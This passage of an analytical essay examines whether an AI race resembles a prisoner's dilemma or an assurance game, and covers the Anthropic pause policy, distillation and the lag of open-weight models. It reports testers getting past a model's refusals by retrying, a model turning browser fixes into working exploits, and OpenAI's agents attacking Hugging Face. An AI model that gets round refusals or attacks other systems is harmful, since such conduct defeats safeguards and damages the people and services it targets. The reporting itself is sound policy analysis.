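| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still does best by racing if B races, but now does best by pausing if B pauses. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Either both developers pause or both race. A joint pause is stable once each developer expects the other to keep to it.

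Let p be the probability A assigns to B pausing. A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so pausing is better if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2p from pausing and 2 + 2p from racing, so A gains 1 by racing whatever it believes about B.

The tables differ only in that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. Their order represents whether a developer or state would rather race alone or pause together, and much of the dispute about AI races is about which order is right.

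*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile the two are. If safety work slows capability growth, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this definition has no term for a disaster that would harm both countries, so it rules out the assurance game by assumption. The paper puts capability first because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts that advocates of racing are describing a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the actual situation is one. They argue that racing raises several risks to the racer and makes its opponents more likely to race too.

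### How a belief can bring about the race it predicts

If A is convinced that nobody can stop AI, it will expect B to race, so it will set p at zero and race in either game. B sees this and races as well, and each concludes that it was right about the other. The belief changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where both would have raced anyway, but in the assurance game it may leave each with a payoff of 2 instead of 4. An outside observer would see both developers racing in either case and could not tell which game they were playing.

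In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the idea of an AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. When one country invests more in AI for its own protection, another may see this as a threat and invest more too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, applies the argument to a 2024 proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Mateusz thinks that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular uses of AI at the time, and that such a programme might itself have started a race to AGI. The evidence about Chinese intentions is uncertain and now dated. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive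 announced a plan to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, with more than $53 billion of investment. This could be a sign that China was always going to race, or a response to American companies that had announced the same goal.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The paper concludes that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only from a taste for risk. In the experiment, the risk fell on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster could also harm a careful rival.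 That should leave the rival worse off and more afraid of falling behind.

Those who believe the race is inevitable may still be right. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, each side will keep racing without an enforceable agreement. In an assurance game, however, each side would pause if it expected the other to, so telling each that the other will never stop is likely to prevent a pause that both want.

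### Safety precautions in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

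A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The larger μ is, the more a team's skill matters compared with any advantage it gains by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his coauthors solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2.

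| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams, n, and the enmity between them, e. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), where μ is the importance of skill. The risk is zero once μ is at least en. Merging two teams or making them less hostile therefore lowers the risk in much the same way as making skill more important.

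When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because being more careful would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. With the same e, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes no risk. Teams that don't know who is ahead cannot adjust their precautions to a close rival in this way.

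Adding a team can reduce the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if μ and e are both low.

AI companies publish test results, and outside organisations rank their models within days. If Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI development is a good guide, this openness makes a close race more dangerous. But they also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree on a slowdown. It would help if teams could see whether their rivals were keeping to an agreement without learning how capable those rivals were, though an inspector may find it hard to check compliance without also seeing capabilities.

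How many teams count as racing is also open to interpretation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of whose members dismissed concerns about safety. Few of those programmes could have reached the frontier, and a team with no chance of winning puts no pressure on the leader.

The model is about the safeguards that the winning team will use. In it, every team enters the race and one always wins, so it cannot be used to show that halting AI is impossible. Any team may choose complete safety, but doing so usually makes a less careful team more likely to win. That risk gives a careful team a reason to compromise on safety, but also a reason to seek an agreement with the others.

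### Why racing might defeat itself

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing.

If superintelligence would put China or Russia at America's mercy, then those countries have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before America finishes building it. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals will keep up if their spies can steal the research and may decide that a military strike is their only option if they can't. A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the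 rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

A state may not stop building superintelligence merely because it threatens humanity. For example, the United States might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same leaders would do better to hold back.

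Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, compared with one in two in the earlier assurance game. The better a joint pause is compared with racing alone, the less trust it requires, so they think imperfect inspections would be enough.

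The 10 is their own number, however, and a government that expected to control superintelligence and to get it before anyone could interfere might rank racing alone first. Some American officials seem to think this way. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A state is also more likely to keep an agreement if inspectors would discover cheating quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of a kept agreement at 1 and expresses the value of winning the race relative to it. A state that cheats has about an even chance of winning the race that follows if its rival finds out quickly, but a much higher chance if it can first build a lead in secret. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing or a disaster is worth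 nothing, and the race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. With an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.8, so the state should keep the agreement. If secrecy raises that chance to 90 per cent, cheating is worth 1.44 and becomes the better choice.

Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would need the very largest data centres. They draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart. Yet in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical. Katzke and Futerman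 accept this about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. The exception is plausible if superintelligence comes from a separate government project, but less so if it comes from the next model that a company trains for its paying customers.

### Four outcomes for two states

A newer model shows how one game can turn into the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, imagine two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a state that is racing wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a state that has paused wins, there is none. Four quantities determine what the states do:

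- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if a safe victory by the rival costs a state nothing, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the outcome is for a given gap.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. Suppose that the two are equally capable, that W is 1 and that σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that has paused then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas in the paper give these payoffs to each state:

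| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

The payoffs are in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma when C is 1, and as in the assurance game when C is 5. The order changes at about 1.6, and above about 8.9 a state would pause even if its rival raced. Roussel and his coauthors call the three results Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. If W falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 but σ rises to 0.2, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

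The fourth result, Subversion, occurs only when one state is clearly ahead. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states do the same thing. The leader will then pause whatever its rival does, provided C is above about 1.4. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so until C reaches about 3.6.

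A column in The New Indian Express describes Amodei's September plan as a case of Subversion, because he wants the leaders to slow down and also wants to deny China chips. In the model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, because the follower has less to lose by gambling. It also makes the gamble less likely to succeed. If Δ is 0.4, the follower has about an 8 per cent chance of beating a leader that has paused. Chip controls might therefore make a pause by the leader safer but a joint pause harder to negotiate.

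The result depends heavily on what "pause" means. In the model, a pause is a delay for safety work rather than a permanent ban. It removes all risk of catastrophe, and one of the two states still goes on to win the race to superintelligence. A pause that removed only part of the risk would be less attractive. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

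Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly think losing control of AI would be very harmful. Their evidence includes the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. But the most recent government action they cite is from 2024. President Trump withdrew the previous administration's executive order on AI safety soon after taking office in 2025, and his remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a W close to 1. However, the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that it also sees some harm in losing control.

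### Whether the race has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson reject the assumption, shared by all these models, that the winner gets something the loser cannot soon have. The space race had a clear end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but military AI capabilities keep accumulating. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival or destroying its ability to do research. They also argue that a leader's advances spill over to its competitors. In 2017 Google published the design on which modern language models are based, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic recently reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own systems on its models' answers. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, but those depend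 on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy.

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that being first to develop a technology usually doesn't change the balance of power. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but every developed country now has it and the balance of power didn't change. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, and that a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI. He makes an exception for a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes some threshold and improves itself almost overnight into something vastly more capable. But he argues that nobody would then have time to correct the system's faults, and the winner would probably lose control of it. He objects to people who dismiss the dangers on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology,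 then refuse any delay on the grounds that the race is all-important.

In Roussel's model, a technology without a finish line has a low W. Two equally capable states with σ at 0.1 would both prefer a joint pause to racing alone if W were below about 0.39, even if C were zero. A W that low would remove the strategic reason to race, but companies would still have a commercial reason to build. Arbel and Tokson expect development to continue without a race, but with more time for testing.

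Those who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI, unlike electricity, can do research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared the military advantage of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months at the right moment could become very large. Alexander doubted this because he thought computing power would limit progress. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei reported in September 2026 is evidence of acceleration, but not of an overnight leap. Arbel and Tokson think that diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader, and that the follower would catch up after entering the same cycle of self-improvement.

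So a great deal depends on what the leader could do before the follower caught up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a far superior AI could not reliably disarm a country with nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks. Mateusz adds that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, warns that a country might still attack if it believed, even wrongly, that its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it.

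Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence also has to consider Katzke and Futerman's argument that the more powerful it is, the worse it would be to lose control of it. In Roussel's model, W cannot exceed 1, but C has no upper limit. An enormous prize therefore doesn't justify racing unless one also believes that the winner would probably keep control or that the rival will race in any case.

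### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause development if adequate safeguards would not be ready before it reached the next level. The pledge didn't depend on what other companies did, although Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned it might if its rivals made no similar commitments.

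In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this pledge. It argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

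Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically replaced hard commitments with its own judgement about costs and benefits, though he credited it with admitting this openly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Later that year, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, so the claim is too strong if taken literally.

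The change of policy fits either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company always gains by dropping a promise to pause. In the assurance game, it gains if it thinks its rivals will probably race, and Kaplan's remark about competitors suggests that the company did think so. The games differ on what the old pledge could have achieved if rivals had believed it. In the assurance game, a rival would have done best by pausing too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would have done best by racing, and the company that paused would have lost its advantage.

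A promise to do whatever the other side does works in both games if the other side can see and believe it. If A will match B's choice, B can only choose between a joint pause and a joint race, and it prefers the pause. Anthropic could therefore have replaced its old pledge with a stronger one by stating exactly what its rivals would have to do for it to stop and how it would check that they had. With only general recommendations to the industry, a rival still has to guess whether Anthropic would stop.

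Amodei also makes a seemingly contrary claim, that a single company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition spread it. Safety techniques spread when a company publishes them. Good practices attract recruits, favourable coverage and sometimes customers, so rivals copy them to avoid losing people. He says this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. He doesn't mean that careful companies should try to build AI before careless ones do, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

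The first table shows how this might work. Suppose a company that races while its rival pauses loses recruits and customers worth b points to that rival. The lone racer then gets 4 − b and the lone pauser gets 1 + b. If b is greater than 1, each company does best by pausing, whatever the other does. When both pause, neither loses recruits or customers to the other.

The outcome then depends on whether b is larger than the cost of the practice. Publishing safety tests is fairly cheap, and a company might well do it to keep a few excellent researchers. Giving up frontier training could cost a company most of its future income, and recruits alone seem unlikely to make up for that. Amodei's main evidence is that rivals took an interest in Anthropic's practices after losing candidates over them, but the rivals may have had other reasons for their interest. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks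 have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Practices that become law bind rivals regardless of what recruits think of them.

According to the argument in the February policy, if one leading company pauses alone, its rivals will carry on and the least careful of them will set the pace. According to the Race to the Top, if a leading company adopts a visible safeguard, its rivals will copy it, and sooner if they are losing recruits over it. Both predictions can be true if the safeguard is a small burden and the pause is a large one, and Amodei seems to hold roughly this view, since he wants legislation to govern the pace of development. The predictions conflict for moderately burdensome measures, such as a training delay of several weeks. If rivals also delayed, without any law or agreement, one company's example would have more influence than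 the February policy suggests. If they used the time to catch up, that would support the policy's argument for not pausing alone.

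## The spread of open models: what cannot be taken back

When a developer pauses, its rivals seldom start from nothing, because much of what a leading developer knows eventually reaches them. This leakage is a good reason to think that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. It is also one of the main reasons people give for thinking that nobody can stop AI, but whether anyone can prevent the next capability is a separate question.

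### How others get hold of a capability

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to pass on a capability. A developer that only sells access can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once people can download the weights and run them on private machines. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

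Developers also publish methods, as Google did with the design behind modern language models. Keeping a method secret may only delay others. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how a small team of academics with limited public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Distillation means sending a stronger model many questions, collecting its answers, and training another model to produce similar ones. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Ho thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62.1 per cent on a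 test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5 for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8 on the same test, but 83.9 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3. Small models can evidently learn a narrow skill this way more easily than broad knowledge.

Spies can steal weights or research. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies' networked data centres easier targets than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets. They mention at least one known breach in which intruders took a major AI company's data. A thief may keep a stolen model private, so theft can add just one new owner, while publication adds thousands.

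Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but also from universities to the richest developers. Leading companies can slow departures by paying well. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Finally, rivals learn something just from seeing that it can be done. Ho calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one man had done it. OpenAI's first reasoning models had this effect in 2024. Arbel and Tokson add that their release moved the contest away from chips and capital, where American companies were far ahead, and towards algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete.

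| Route | What others get | How the developer can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model | Keep the next model's weights private |
| Published methods | A recipe, often incomplete | Stop publishing |
| Distillation | An imperfect copy of the model's skills | Detect and block the accounts involved |
| Theft | Weights, code or research | Improve security |
| Staff moves | Experience, including of what failed | Pay people enough to stay |
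| Knowledge that it works | A reason to try | Keep the result secret |

A developer can therefore at least partly close every route from now on, but it can rarely recover what others already have. A company that blocked all distillation tomorrow could not delete the answers its competitors had saved.

### Recalling a model and stopping the next one

Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. If every developer in the world had stopped training the next day, people with suitable computers could still have run Kimi, and no government could have found every copy. But nobody would have built anything more capable than the best model that already existed. So even if nobody can recall a released model, it does not follow that frontier progress cannot be stopped.

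Copying a model is also far cheaper than training a better one, which takes a long series of experiments. Ho found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the Chinese maker of the GLM models) combined. Most of the computing that AI companies buy goes into experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could get everything they needed by copying.

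Open release does make the next step easier, though. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta had published, and Meta then reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Researchers can also use a published model to write code for building its successor. As more capable models are released, more groups might be able to take the next step, and a coalition trying to block it would have to include more of them. But each group would still need many chips.

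### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even if nobody leaks anything, later developers also benefit because better methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach the same capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of k each year and the price of computation stays the same, a training run that costs C today will cost C/k^t after t years. If k is 3, a $100 million run will cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $3.7 million after three.

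A threefold annual fall is a reasonable starting figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would bring the cost of the $100 million run down to between about $700,000 and $17 million after three years.

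A follower can sometimes do much better. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, whose full version had come out only weeks earlier, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* attributes some of the unusually large reductions in computation for R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models to distillation or data labelling. Reductions that depend on a stronger model are available only to a developer that has one to learn from, so they don't show how much computation it would take to go beyond the frontier.

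The falling cost of reaching a given capability matters most for a halt that is meant to last. Suppose governments banned training runs above $100 million to keep everyone below a certain capability. If the cost of reaching it fell threefold each year, a developer could do so for $3.7 million after three years, and governments would have to lower the limit 27-fold or restrict research as well. A ban that also prevented large experiments would slow the fall in cost, because researchers need experiments to find better methods. The claim that nobody can hold AI at a fixed level for ever is therefore much more plausible than the claim that nobody can do so for two years.

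### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates how long a leading developer can expect to keep a capability out of general circulation. Epoch AI first estimated this lag with its Capabilities Index in October 2025 and updated the estimate in May 2026.

For the update, researchers identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this rule, which is lenient because an open model can pass it while probably still being behind. When the researchers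 required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag was six months.

Even that estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index can only include models that outsiders have tested widely.

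AISI measured models' hacking ability by giving each one five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and by testing how far models could carry an attack through simulated company networks without help. A full attack on one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older than itself, which had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

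AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says they do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Evidence since July suggests open models did not close that gap quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than the four months AISI had found for its predecessor on short tasks, though it used a different index.

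*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figures. For each major open release, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index.

| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
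| AISI, hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last two rows are for the same model. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, so a figure measured on a release date is the lag at its shortest, whereas Epoch's daily average includes the days between releases. The lag also depends on the subject, so the claim that open models are "three months behind" is incomplete without one.

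### When followers lose the model they were copying

If followers have been distilling a leader's models and the leader stops building new ones, the lag would shrink to zero once the followers matched its last model. Frontier progress would probably also slow, because the followers would no longer have a stronger model to learn from. Evidence about distillation gives a rough idea of how fast they could go alone, which the earlier leader-follower model left open.

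Ho guesses that distillation can make a developer's computing go several times further, but probably not ten times, and he calls the evidence patchy. Suppose it saves a follower three-quarters of the computation it would otherwise need. Once the follower passes the leader's last model, it has no stronger model to distill from, so its next step takes four times as much computation as it would have with one. If its computing budget doubles each year and better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year. It then makes up the loss in ln 4/ln 6 years, or about nine months. If distillation had been saving nine-tenths, this would take about 15 months.

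That calculation assumes that the follower finds better methods by itself. If it had been getting those from the leader too, only its budget would still grow, so it would need two years to make up a fourfold loss and would progress more slowly afterwards. Both estimates also assume that no other strong model is available. If Anthropic alone stopped, a Chinese developer could distil from OpenAI or Google instead and would probably lose little. It would face the full loss only if every American leader stopped.

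Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a partial test. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The estimated reduction is Anthropic's own and may have missed distillers it failed to detect. If it is roughly right, a leading developer can do a good deal to limit distillation without stopping its own work.

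In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the Chinese lag, previously three to six months, could grow to nine if the curbs on distillation held Chinese developers back further. If the lag grew over a year from four and a half months, the midpoint of the earlier range, to nine, Chinese developers would have made seven and a half months' worth of the leaders' progress in twelve months, or about five-eighths of the leaders' speed. At that rate, they would need a little over three years to do what the leaders would have done in two.

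But the nine months is a forecast, and the one-year period is an assumption. The United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies around the same time, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to those chips. Nobody can yet separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing Claude's answers.

There is also evidence that the followers can do a lot alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic announced its defences and was 64 days behind the frontier, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 at its release. Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the defences took effect, so this does not show that the defences failed. However, Ho suggests that a new training run typically takes three months. If so, Moonshot could hardly have started from scratch after the Claude model it matched came out, although it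 might have used Claude's answers in the last stages of training.

Zhipu also has a long record. It was founded in 2019 and released a large model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* therefore attributes the newer model's success simply to the company being very good at its work. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's results on hacking tests fit similar allegations against Moonshot. A company can be skilled and also copy, and a capable team would get more out of the answers it collected from other models.

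On this evidence, if every leading American developer stopped, Chinese developers would probably continue, but more slowly than the frontier moves now. The size of the slowdown is very uncertain. If Ho is right that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it, losing American models to distill from would probably slow a company such as Zhipu but not stop it.

### Open release as a check on concentrated power

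Some people welcome the spread of open models because they fear that one company or government might otherwise control AI. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines does not depend on its developer, who cannot read their data, change the model or take it away. Researchers can study its weights for safety problems. Open models are also often cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

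Open models can also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

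The dispute is partly about speed, and one experiment supports Papadatos. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already repaired these faults, but an attacker could still exploit them before users received the repairs. The lag between closed and open models helps defenders, and AISI describes it as preparation time in which those with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

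A more basic limit of open release as a check on power is that it does more to prevent a company from monopolising an existing capability than to prevent it from getting ahead. An open model three months behind the leaders gives the public a good alternative to the closed models of three months ago, but no say over what the leaders build next. If a leader gained a decisive advantage within those months, the open model would arrive too late to prevent it. A large model also needs expensive hardware, so many users would still depend on whoever rents out the chips.

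Publishing a model's weights also gives a single developer a kind of control that the usual claim overlooks. Any company with a model near the frontier can make that capability public this way, whatever other companies do. Afterwards, no company, government or coalition can be sure of withdrawing it. If the developer misjudged the danger, everyone else has to live with the decision. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models for hacking risks reportedly did not cover open models.

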